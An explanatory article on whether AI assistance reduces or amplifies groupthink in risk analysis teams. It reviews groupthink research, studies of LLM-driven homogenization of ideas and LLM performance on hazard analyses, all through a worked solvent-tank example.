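# Does AI assistance reduce or amplify groupthink in risk analysis teams?

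## Groupthink and how a risk analysis is made

Groupthink is a group's tendency to agree too early, without properly examining alternatives and doubts. In a risk analysis, people identify what could go wrong with a factory, a hospital or a computer system, and judge how likely and how harmful each mishap would be. Teams usually do this work because no single person knows every part of a factory. A team that agrees too early can overlook the possibility of an accident that later happens.

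A risk analysis team can now consult a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions, argues and writes in ordinary language. An LLM asked what could go wrong with a storage tank may suggest a failure that nobody in the room had thought of. But if five colleagues each ask the same LLM, they may all come to the meeting with much the same list and the same gaps, each believing that the other four worked independently. Whether AI reduces or amplifies groupthink therefore depends largely on the step of the analysis at which the team uses it, and on what is meant by "groupthink", since the word covers several different problems.

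### The steps of a risk analysis

In an invented example, a small chemical plant keeps solvent in one large outdoor tank and fills it from road tankers. A new supplier is about to take over the deliveries. Five people have to decide whether the unloading procedure is still safe: the plant manager (who chairs the meeting), a process engineer, a shift operator, a maintenance planner and a safety officer.

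The team starts by listing scenarios. A hose could burst, a spark could ignite the vapour, a driver could pull away with the hose still attached, or the tank could overflow. Scenario coverage is the share of the relevant ways things could go wrong that the team has listed. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody has the complete list, but a scenario missing at this stage gets no estimate and no safeguard later. An LLM might lengthen each person's list while leaving the team as a whole with fewer different ideas. This growing similarity of ideas or judgements across people, even where each person's own work improves, is called homogenization.

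Then the team estimates how likely each scenario is and how severe it would be. The danger here is anchoring, the pull of a first number or idea on later judgements, even when people try to adjust away from it. Suppose the engineer starts by estimating that an overflow will happen once in 200 years. The operator, who would have said once in 20, may now say once in 100. The first number could also come from an LLM.

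In the discussion that follows, the members compare their estimates and explain them. The operator knows that the tank's high-level alarm gives so many false warnings that the night shift silences it. The maintenance planner knows that the automatic shut-off valve has been waiting six weeks for a spare part, and the engineer knows that the new supplier's tankers pump faster than the old ones. Each fact looks like a nuisance on its own, but together they make an overflow the most urgent item on the list. The team can see this only if all three people share what they know. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for this kind of task, in which the best answer appears only if members share facts that each holds alone.

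Next somebody challenges the draft judgement, for example by asking what happens if the alarm and the valve both fail on the same night. Finally the manager signs off, perhaps on the condition that the valve gets its part first. Overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, can happen at any step, but it is especially awkward at sign-off because no later step remains to catch the mistake. Real teams go back and forth more than this order suggests, but at each step they mostly work on what the previous one let through.

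### Janis's theory and its mixed record

William H. Whyte Jr. coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, according to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter. Irving Janis, a research psychologist at Yale, developed the theory and presented it in a 1971 article and in books published in 1972 and 1982. He wanted to know how President Kennedy and a circle of very able advisers could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 article, Janis blamed a drive for agreement so strong that it overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. He argued that members of a close and friendly group adopt its norms and go easy on one another's ideas, even in their private thinking, and that fear of punishment is not the main reason.

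In *Groupthink*, Aldag (2022) sorts the theory's conditions for groupthink into three groups. The first is cohesion, the closeness of the members, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. The second is faults in how the group works: isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite solution, the lack of a methodical procedure, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The third is stress, for instance after a recent failure or when members have little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

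Janis counted eight symptoms of groupthink. The group feels invulnerable, explains away warnings, takes its own morality for granted and holds crude stereotypes of its opponents. Members press doubters to fall in line, censor themselves and mistake silence for unanimity. A few become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., one of Kennedy's advisers, objected to the invasion in a memorandum but said almost nothing in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside at a birthday party and said that the president had decided and that it was time to help. Self-censorship also matters when a team analyzes the risks of a solvent tank, though stereotypes of an enemy hardly do. The operator who knows about the silenced alarm also knows which colleagues silence it, and may keep quiet to protect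 them.

Janis drew nine remedies from two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Most of them would suit the plant. The leader should state no preference at the start, ask every member to act as a critic, and accept criticism too. Outside experts should come to meetings and challenge the core members. The core members should also test the group's reasoning on trusted colleagues. Several groups under different leaders should work on the same question, and each group should sometimes split up and compare results. One member should play devil's advocate, arguing against the prevailing view whatever they believe. In dealings with a rival, the group should spend a long session on the rival's warning signals. After reaching a preliminary agreement, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting to discuss remaining doubts. Janis admitted that these remedies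 take time and can hurt feelings.

The theory became famous much faster than researchers tested it. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. None had confirmed the whole chain from conditions through symptoms to defective decision-making, and few experiments had produced the bad decisions that are groupthink's supposed hallmark. Aldag reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions in 2000. Two came out as Janis would have expected, and seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

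Cohesion is central to the theory but has the weakest support. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical case studies and eleven laboratory studies and found little sign that close-knit groups suffer more from groupthink. In several experiments, their members censored themselves less. *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, is a partial exception, since it found that groups made poor decisions when they were given a common label and their members' self-esteem was threatened. According to Esser, the threat was that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. But groups with neither the label nor the threat decided just as badly, which a simple version of the theory doesn't easily explain.

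The evidence is stronger for the effects of leadership and procedure. In an experiment by Carrie Leana that Esser reviews, groups whose leaders announced a preferred solution early discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's, although the members privately agreed with it less. Esser also describes the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean, which met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of its symptoms. The researchers who studied the jury credited its methodical procedure. When experimenters held group members accountable for a decision, the groups found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. These studies predate LLMs, but they give some reason to worry that an AI's answer shown at the start of a meeting could have the same effect as a manager's early opinion, and that people might defer to it without being convinced.

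So the full model is doubtful, but parts of it are useful. Aldag, a severe critic, doesn't object to people using "groupthink" simply to mean an excessive drive towards agreement, as long as they don't treat every example as proof of Janis's theory.

### Three problems under one name

Even in that looser sense, "groupthink" covers social pressure to agree, failure to share facts, and blind spots that everybody has even without pressure. It is useful to distinguish these because AI may reduce one while increasing another.

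Schlesinger's silence is an example of social pressure, in which a person has a doubt but doesn't voice it. An LLM has no career or friendships to protect, so it can raise an objection with little social risk. The operator may also find it easier to type a worry into a chat window than to say it in front of the manager, though the manager may still not take it seriously.

People can fail to share facts even when nobody pressures them to stay quiet. The maintenance planner may not mention the missing part because nobody asked, or because it seemed a matter for the workshop. An LLM that collects written notes from all five people before the meeting could bring the alarm, the valve and the faster pumps together on one page. But handing the whole discussion to AI systems does not solve the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*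 (2025) reports failures in groups of LLMs that each hold part of the information. These failures occurred across different prompts, group sizes and model families, and adding more LLMs made things worse.

A team has a shared blind spot when its members all overlook the same failure, even though nobody is hiding or forgetting anything. This may happen to five people with the same training, or to five people who consulted the same LLM. Their errors are then correlated, meaning that they go wrong on the same cases in the same direction. AI seems most likely to do harm through shared blind spots, and the harm is difficult to notice because, to the team, it looks like five people confirming one another.

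A group can also create a blind spot when its members watch one another. Brown (2026), in *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights to Mimic*, describes informational cascades among managers, surgeons and investors, in which people set aside what they know and copy those around them. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models this mathematically with perfectly rational agents who put no pressure on one another. Each agent has a private hint about the right answer and sees what the others choose, but not their hints. If a fixed amount of information is spread over more and more agents, each hint becomes weaker, and the chance that everybody follows the first round's majority for any given number of rounds approaches certainty. Each round without a dissenter makes the majority look slightly more trustworthy, which further delays the first dissent.

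### How shared information can end the search early

In a cascade, private information gets lost. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, used a hiring game to test whether sharing everything protects a team from groupthink. Ten managers repeatedly hire from ten groups of candidates and learn immediately whether each hire succeeded. A manager can try an unfamiliar group, which is risky but informative, or go back to one that has worked before. In half of the games, each manager sees only their own results. In the other half, everyone sees every choice and outcome, unaltered. In some games one group of candidates is better than the rest, and in others all ten are equally good.

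Three kinds of players took part. The Bayesian learners were computer programs that update their estimates by the rules of probability. The LLM players ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human players were 2,000 people recruited online, who earned bonuses for good hires and could tell the groups apart only by the colour of an icon. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the study, adds hiring professionals. *PNAS Nexus* has since published the work. A report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Предвзятость при коллективном найме* (2026) ("Bias in collective hiring"), gives the figures for 400 people with recruiting experience or related training, who chose interns from ten universities, two of which were equally strong.

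In the table, "evenness" stands for entropy, a measure that is highest when all ten groups get the same number of hires.

| Players | Benefit of sharing when some candidates were better | Effect of sharing among equally good candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners, 1,000 rounds | 2.1% more successful hires | Evenness 11% lower; some groups got under 1% of hires |
| GPT-4o agents, 200 rounds | 4.75% more successful hires | Evenness 58% lower; about 80% of hires from one group |
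| Online participants, 50 rounds | 17% more successful hires | Evenness 49% lower; one group usually took over half of the final hires |
| Hiring professionals | The two strong universities got 82.4% of hires, against 56% without sharing | One of the two got 69.6%, its equal 12.8% |

Gao and Bai trace both the good and the bad results to a single process. Early in the game, one group produces a few successes by luck. Ten managers working alone each see different early results, so between them they keep trying most of the groups. Managers who share results all see the same lucky successes and move towards the same group. That group then collects more successes because it gets more hires, while the others no longer get the trials that would have shown them to be just as good. If one group is better, ending exploration early saves time (the Bayesian learners found the best group about 170 rounds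 sooner). If several are equally good, the managers wrongly agree that one is best. Gao and Bai varied the number of players, their starting beliefs and their strategies, and the bias shrank in some versions but never went away.

GPT-4o's players concentrated their hires the most, but the comparison is rough because the three kinds of players had very different numbers of rounds. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones are not obviously better in this respect. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* reports on a related study in which LLMs sorted candidates by group about 65% more strongly than people did. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 did so more than earlier, less capable models.

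Managers in the hiring game got feedback every round, whereas a plant may run for decades without a solvent tank overflowing, so a risk team has even less chance to learn that it has favoured the wrong scenario. Neglecting some options also has different consequences. When all groups were equally good, the Bayesian learners lost nothing by hiring from only a few of them, though this was unfair to the candidates. In a risk analysis, the scenarios a team neglects can still happen. If the first ten minutes produce a convincing story about a burst hose and everybody adds details to it, the team may well analyse hose failures thoroughly but miss other causes of an overflow.

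### The value of independent judgements

According to Kommersant, the researchers conclude that telling recruiters to be objective is not enough, and that employers have to change how colleagues exchange information. The usual reason for delaying the exchange is that if five people estimate the chance of an overflow separately, some will guess too high and some too low, and part of the error cancels out when they compare estimates. If all five have seen the same number first, they tend to err in the same direction, and averaging can't correct that. Listing scenarios separately helps in a similar way, because one person may think of a scenario that another missed.

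*Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* shows that unlimited information exchange can make a group's beliefs less accurate, even among simulated agents who cooperate, seek the truth and process information perfectly.

Teams can still benefit from exchanging views after working independently. The Delphi method asks people for anonymous, independent opinions with reasons, then circulates them and repeats the round. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites a review in which Delphi groups beat simple statistical pooling of individual judgements in 12 of 14 studies. Collins also describes a small experiment in which groups of five students forecast sales. Open discussion towards a consensus cut the error of the group's average by only 0.8%, and Delphi cut it by 2.3%. Groups that picked their best forecaster and submitted that person's estimate cut it by 7.5%. They would have done better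 still if the chosen forecasters had kept their first answers, because after the discussion they moved towards the group's average and their error grew.

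## Listing scenarios with AI

Before the meeting about the new supplier, the plant manager asks all five team members to write down ten things that could go wrong while a tanker unloads. The manager merges the lists and removes duplicates. The merged list matters most for safety, because the team can discuss a scenario even if only one person thought of it.

Suppose first that nobody uses AI. All five name the burst hose and the overflow. Another eight scenarios appear on two lists each, and 24 appear on only one. The lists have 10 + 16 + 24 = 50 entries in total, covering 2 + 8 + 24 = 34 different scenarios.

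Now suppose that all five people ask the same LLM, keep the same seven suggestions and each add three scenarios that nobody else has. Each list still has ten entries, but the merged list has only 7 + (5 × 3) = 22. In general, if five people each list L scenarios, with c common to all and each of the rest on only one list, the merged list has 5L − 4c. Longer lists may not make up for the overlap. If the LLM helps everyone reach 14 scenarios, ten of them common to all, each list is 40% longer, but the merged list has 30 scenarios, compared with 34 without AI.

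Each person's list may well be better than before, even though the team has lost twelve scenarios. The maintenance planner, who might have ended with a slippery step and a missing clipboard, now lists static electricity and a badly fitting hose coupling. Someone marking the lists separately would give all five a higher mark. The team might even be better off overall if the LLM's seven suggestions include something serious that none of the 34 covered, but counting scenarios can't settle that.

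### Why separate chats give similar answers

An LLM learns to write by predicting the next piece of text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, explain that this training favours likely continuations over unusual ones. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful but tends to reduce variety again. Sourati and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop, in which people absorb the common answers and start to think alike even without the LLM.

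Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, separate two causes of narrow lists. They asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness products each, then sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form the product took. These three dimensions had 28 categories in total, giving 810 possible combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89.

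One cause is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. If the first scenario on a list is a burst hose, the next few may be a worn hose, a kinked hose and a loose hose. People and GPT-4o were equally prone to this. Each new idea added about one new category on average, out of a possible three.

The other cause is where each list starts. Each person knows a different small part of the world, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start with different ideas. An LLM has learned from millions of people, but it blends what they know, and each new session starts from the same blend. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered about nine. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the figure fell to 4.2. The lowest possible figure is three, because each idea has one category in each of three dimensions. The ten Sol sessions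 were therefore starting with almost the same product.

A single user can hardly notice the problem, because one session's list is about as varied as a colleague's would be.

### What happened when people brainstormed with AI

The first well-known evidence came from creative writing. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received ideas from an LLM wrote stories that were individually more creative but more similar to one another. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, suspected that an LLM might widen the range of each user's ideas and make users feel more creative, while the group's ideas converged.

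In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School published a brainstorming study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They reanalysed and extended experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, in which people did creative tasks with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help. Lee and Chung had found that ChatGPT's users came up with more original and useful ideas. Meincke's team examined how much different users' ideas overlapped.

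In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts, and nine people who had never been in contact named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea in the unaided group was unique. Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons.

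The toy is the most extreme example, and other details of the experiments may limit how far it generalizes. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that one of the experiments showed no clear drop in diversity, perhaps because the task left so little room for variety that even unaided people gave similar answers. It also reports that many participants typed similar prompts, so part of the convergence came from the users. The models were old, and Axios' *Study* (2025) identifies them as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It adds that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still much less diverse than people's. Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that later models have not closed this gap, at least for first ideas.

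*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a March 2026 test of whether it matters which part of the work the AI does. In the test, 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, each wrote four metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as the worst film they had ever seen, and explained each one. Some worked alone. Others saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before they wrote. A third group invented their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain them.

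The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the rest of its pool, so a lower number means more variety.

| How people worked | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped to explain people's own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The pool of ideas narrowed when the AI supplied them, but stayed about as varied as without AI when people did. The differences look small, but the effect of AI ideas on native speakers was larger than the original gap between native and non-native speakers. The non-native speakers, who had 34 first languages between them, added variety that nearly disappeared once everybody saw suggestions from the same source.

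Dong and Yakura also had 351 people rate the metaphors without knowing how the writers had produced them. AI ideas made the metaphors more apt and better explained for both native and non-native speakers. On novelty and surprise, native speakers gained most at the low end of the range, and among non-native speakers only about the weakest fifth gained at all. The AI therefore improved poor ideas more than the best ones. Individual writers still had a good reason to use it, which is a problem for anyone who wants a varied pool of ideas.

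These writers never met, and most had no special knowledge of their subject. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports an experiment in a setting closer to a workplace. In it, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in 2024 developing products for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the last workshop). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then scored the proposals.

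Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. The difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from individuals without AI.

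The result on expertise boundaries matters more for a risk team. Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical products and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. That difference disappeared when they used AI. Proposals from pairs without AI clustered at the technical or commercial end, probably because one partner dominated, while those from pairs with AI spread more evenly across the middle.

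This is good for a single proposal, and could help a small plant that has no process engineer on site, but it could be a loss for a pool of lists. The manager invited an operator and an engineer because they would write different lists. If AI gives both of them a sensible mixture of human error and equipment failure, each list is more balanced, but items the engineer already had may replace the unusual ones that only an operator would think of. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because the researchers measured how technical the ideas were, not how many distinct ones the company received.

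*The Cybernetic Teammate* also reports that AI did not homogenize quality. Each participant or pair began with five ideas, and the gap in score between the best and the worst of the five was about the same with and without AI. This does not contradict the other experiments, because five proposals for the same toothbrush could also have widely spread scores. People may also be worse at choosing from an AI-assisted list, since unassisted pairs picked the best of their five ideas about half the time and people with AI did so only about 37% of the time.

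### Deciding whether two scenarios are the same

Any claim about the variety of ideas depends on how researchers measure the similarity between them. Most use text embeddings, in which a computer model turns each text into a long list of numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and texts with related meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score for two arrows a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Dong and Yakura compared each metaphor's arrow with the average arrow of all the other metaphors on the same topic.

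Comparing embeddings is quick and treats every text the same way, but it picks up wording as well as meaning. In one example from Deng and colleagues, two people both recommended eating more fruit, but they worded it differently and the similarity was only 0.37. Two LLM ideas, for a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. People phrase the same idea in many ways, while an LLM describes different ideas in the same style, so embeddings make people look more varied and LLMs less varied than they are. When Deng and colleagues used embeddings instead of categories, the gap in variety between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large. GPT-4o's ideas were still less varied when measured by category, so the narrowing is real even if some earlier studies overstated it.

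Dong and Yakura's results show the same weakness. When they embedded the metaphors together with the explanations, the group that had used AI only for the explanations also appeared to have less varied ideas. Its ideas were as varied as before, but GPT-4o had given the explanations a common style.

Hazard descriptions are probably even harder to compare. "The high-level alarm fails to sound" and "The night shift silences the high-level alarm" share most of their important words, but the first calls for a new sensor and the second for talking to the night shift and reducing false warnings. "The tank overflows" and "Solvent runs down the outside because nobody stopped the pump" share almost no words but may describe the same accident. The distance between embeddings therefore doesn't indicate whether two risks need different safeguards.

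Matching words is no better. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, compared hazard analyses from different LLMs and found that word matching missed many paraphrases, producing match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than embeddings did. To count the different risks it has listed, a team could instead adapt Deng and colleagues' approach and label each scenario by its cause, the event and the safeguard that fails. Someone who knows the plant would have to check the labels.

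### AI on real hazard lists

Engineers rarely start with a blank page. They have methods that force them to go through a system piece by piece, and researchers have tested LLMs on three of the best known:

- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) asks how each part or function could fail and what would follow, then scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.
- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) goes through a plant diagram section by section and asks what would happen if, say, flow or pressure were higher or lower than intended.
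- System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at who or what controls a process and asks when a command, or the lack of one, would be dangerous.

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams tested the first of these in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* Their article appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, but they ran the test in November 2023, when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for failure modes, an FMEA table and safety advice for common products such as hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers. Thirteen product safety experts supplied 24 assessments.

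The experts rated the failure modes ChatGPT listed as good or better for completeness in 79% of assessments and for accuracy in 71%, but they rated its likelihood scores poor or fair about 70% of the time. Several were surprised at how many failures it listed, including some that weren't obvious. Yet its list for the fire extinguisher left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that outside inspectors have to check it regularly. One expert complained that the advice on hammers would apply equally well to a steak or an aeroplane. Collier and colleagues tried common techniques for improving the prompts, but the main weaknesses remained.

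The missing pressure vessel shows how a long list can mislead. If five analysts had started from that output, they would all have had a respectable set of failure modes with the same omission. A high average rating for completeness is weak evidence that the omissions are harmless.

For HAZOP, the evidence on validity is less encouraging. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same plant diagram and a standard prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini, and compared the worksheets with an expert-prepared one. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which roughly 6 to 13 would be valid at those rates. The proposed safeguards were also mostly procedures, such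 as instructions to staff, with few changes to equipment.

A worksheet can evidently look like an expert's without being right. The same problem arises with embeddings, but here it makes more work for the team, because someone has to read 34 plausible scenarios to find the good ones. A tired reviewer may reject a valid scenario or accept invalid ones.

In early work on STPA and related methods, researchers were cautiously positive about AI as an assistant and doubtful about AI working alone. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had an analyst chat with ChatGPT about possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system and concluded that it might be useful. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied STPA to automatic emergency braking in cars and to the management of electricity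 demand. They judged ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention but thought that with careful design it could outperform human experts, a view they kept in the later journal version. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone. Neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers, although ChatGPT generally did better.

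The solvent tank has to be assessed as a whole system, because its danger lies in the combination of alarm, valve and pumps. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested a similar problem with sensor readings. Five models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B, almost always detected when one reading passed its safety limit. When several readings were high at once but each was still below its own limit, the models consistently gave no precautionary warning. These are older or smaller models, and a stronger one might do better. *ARGOS* (2026), which concerns robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the model. Many LLM hazard tools start from a fixed list of functions and look up the known risks of each, so they miss hazards that arise from several factors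 together.

Tetteh and colleagues try to make the list more complete by giving part of the job to ordinary software. In their 2026 tool, an LLM first describes the system's losses, hazards and controllers. The software then creates four slots for every command a controller can give, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA. The LLM must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The slots keep the LLM from stopping partway through, but it still draws up the list of controllers. If it leaves out the maintenance workshop, the software won't create a slot for a valve that waits six weeks for a part.

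Their work also gives some idea of what newer models add. In one test the tool analysed its own design, and the researchers counted how many of their 29 safety principles for such tools appeared in the result. Claude Opus 4.8 paired with Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15. The HAZOP figures for GPT-4o are therefore not a limit on what AI can do now. However, recovering principles for an AI tool is a different task from spotting a badly placed valve on a plant diagram.

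AI can also find risks that experts miss. *Beyond Words* (2024) compared several LLMs with human experts on a risk analysis task. The experts were more accurate, but some of the models identified valid risks missing from the reference list, and none of the experts did. This is the strongest reason for a team worried about shared blind spots to consult an LLM.

### From product ideas to hazards

The mechanism behind the brainstorming results very likely applies to the solvent tank too. If separate sessions start from the same blend of knowledge when the subject is fitness products, there is little reason to expect otherwise when it is tanker unloading. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a tank can fail in only so many ways and five competent people should all mention an overflow. Some agreement between the lists is a good sign, much as in the Wharton experiment where the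 task left little room for variety.

Variety also has a different value in risk analysis than in product development. A company that wants a new product will develop one or two ideas and drop the others, so it gains if its best idea gets better, even if it misses many others. A risk team has to keep every serious scenario. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dripping coupling costs the plant $2,000 once a year, and that an overflow followed by a fire would cost $50 million once in 500 years, or $100,000 a year on average. If AI helps all five people describe the drip better, but the rare combination that leads to the fire drops off the merged list, the analysis is much worse even though the average entry has improved.

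Dong and Yakura's finding that AI ideas mostly improved the weakest work is therefore less reassuring here than it would be in marketing. Teams often most need help with unusual scenarios, and next-word prediction favours common ones. However, not every rare scenario is useful. A meteorite could hit the tank, for example, and the team would gain nothing from discussing it. A strange idea takes up little time in a brainstorm, but each strange scenario in a HAZOP takes up the time of five people, so the low share of valid scenarios matters as much as the number of distinct ones.

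Risk analysis also depends on local knowledge, whereas nearly anyone can invent a toy from a brick and a fan. The fact that the night shift silences the alarm is in no training data, and the LLM will have it only if somebody types it in. The LLM may usefully suggest that operators could ignore an alarm, but it can't confirm that they do so at this plant. If the operator accepts ten good suggestions and stops there, the analysis will lack the information that is hardest to get elsewhere and contain only suggestions the plant could have obtained at any time.

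### Keeping the merged list wide

The simplest remedy, based on Dong and Yakura's experiment, is for people to write their own scenarios first and then use AI to help describe and explain them. In the worked example, the team would keep its 34 scenarios, and the manager could then ask an LLM once for anything missing. If three of its seven suggestions were new, the merged list would grow to 37. This order clearly helps to produce a longer list. The order of work also affects people's judgement in other ways, and *The Competence Shadow* (2026) proposes a theory of these effects.

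Teams need a rule that people list scenarios themselves, because a busy maintenance planner will notice that the AI's list looks more thorough than their own. Writers in the experiment also got better ratings when the AI supplied the ideas. Teams whose members have different first languages might also let people draft in their own language. In Dong and Yakura's study, non-native English speakers who chose to work with the AI in their native language had slightly more varied pools of ideas than those who used English, though the evidence is tentative.

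When the AI does supply ideas, better prompts can recover much of the lost variety. Deng and colleagues tried personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 164. Personas of ordinary people picked at random from a large collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as the human total. Personas gave the sessions different starting points, but the ideas within each session stayed closer to one theme.

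To counter that, the researchers added a stepwise prompt. GPT-4o wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then wrote out the ideas. They gave people a similar procedure for comparison. The table shows the results for groups of 83.

| Who produced the ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| People | 196 |
| People, stepwise procedure | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o, stepwise prompt | 152 |
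| GPT-4o, stepwise prompt and ordinary personas | 240 |

The procedure that helped GPT-4o so much did not help people, who seem unable to drop a line of thought when told to. The ranking was the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. So an LLM's narrowness depends partly on how people use it, and having everyone type the same question into a fresh chat, which is the default, is about the worst way.

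Dong and Yakura are more pessimistic about personas. They built a persona for each of their writers and ran them on GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human one, even the one from writers who had used AI ideas. The disagreement with Deng and colleagues may come from differences in the tasks or in the personas. Dong and Yakura described people by traits such as age, education, income and first language, while many of Deng and colleagues' personas had a job and a history. If the personas are the reason, a risk team would do better to ask the AI for the views of a tanker driver at the end of a double shift, or of a fire investigator a week after the accident, than for those of a 50-year-old with a degree.

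Raising the "temperature", which makes an LLM's word choice more random, is a poor substitute. Dong and Yakura found that variety rose at first, then levelled off below the human range. Only GPT-4o mini exceeded that level, at the highest setting, where about one word in seven was gibberish.

None of these remedies has been properly tested on hazard lists, where more varied scenarios might also include more invalid ones. A cautious team could run the personas after its members have written their own lists, have the operator and the engineer remove scenarios that can't happen at the plant, and ask explicitly for combinations of faults that would each be tolerable alone. The team still wouldn't know how many scenarios were missing, but it could estimate the number from the overlap between independently written lists.

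## Deciding whether people or the AI go first

If people write their own scenarios before they ask an LLM, the merged list still covers a wide range. A plant manager can save time by having the LLM go first, since it can write a complete hazard analysis of tanker unloading in minutes and the team can spend the afternoon correcting it. The two finished documents might look similar but may omit different hazards, because people search differently when they start from a draft instead of the plant itself.

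### Four working orders

In March 2026 Umair Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, published a mathematical model of this choice. *The Competence Shadow* compares four working orders:

- AI-first: the AI drafts the analysis and people review it.
- Separate: people and the AI analyse the system without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst merges the results.
- Clerical AI: people do all the safety reasoning, while the AI formats documents, fills in templates and cross-checks standards.
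- People-first: a person drafts the analysis, and the AI then looks for gaps.

Siddique considers letting the AI go first both the most common order in practice and the riskiest. Siddique attributes the "competence shadow", in which an AI's draft narrows people's thinking, to framing, attention, self-doubt and time pressure.

A draft influences which risks reviewers think of. If it has headings for the hose, the tank and ignition sources, a reviewer will easily think of another hose failure, but no heading will remind them of a tired night shift. Reviewers also have limited attention, and they can finish checking forty listed scenarios, whereas they may spend all day looking for a forty-first and find nothing. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.

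Self-doubt can keep reviewers from raising the hazards they find. If the operator thinks of one that isn't in the draft, they may assume the omission was justified because the system was trained on so many analyses. A manager who has seen a draft appear in minutes may allow 24 hours for an analysis that used to take 40, which makes the other three effects worse.

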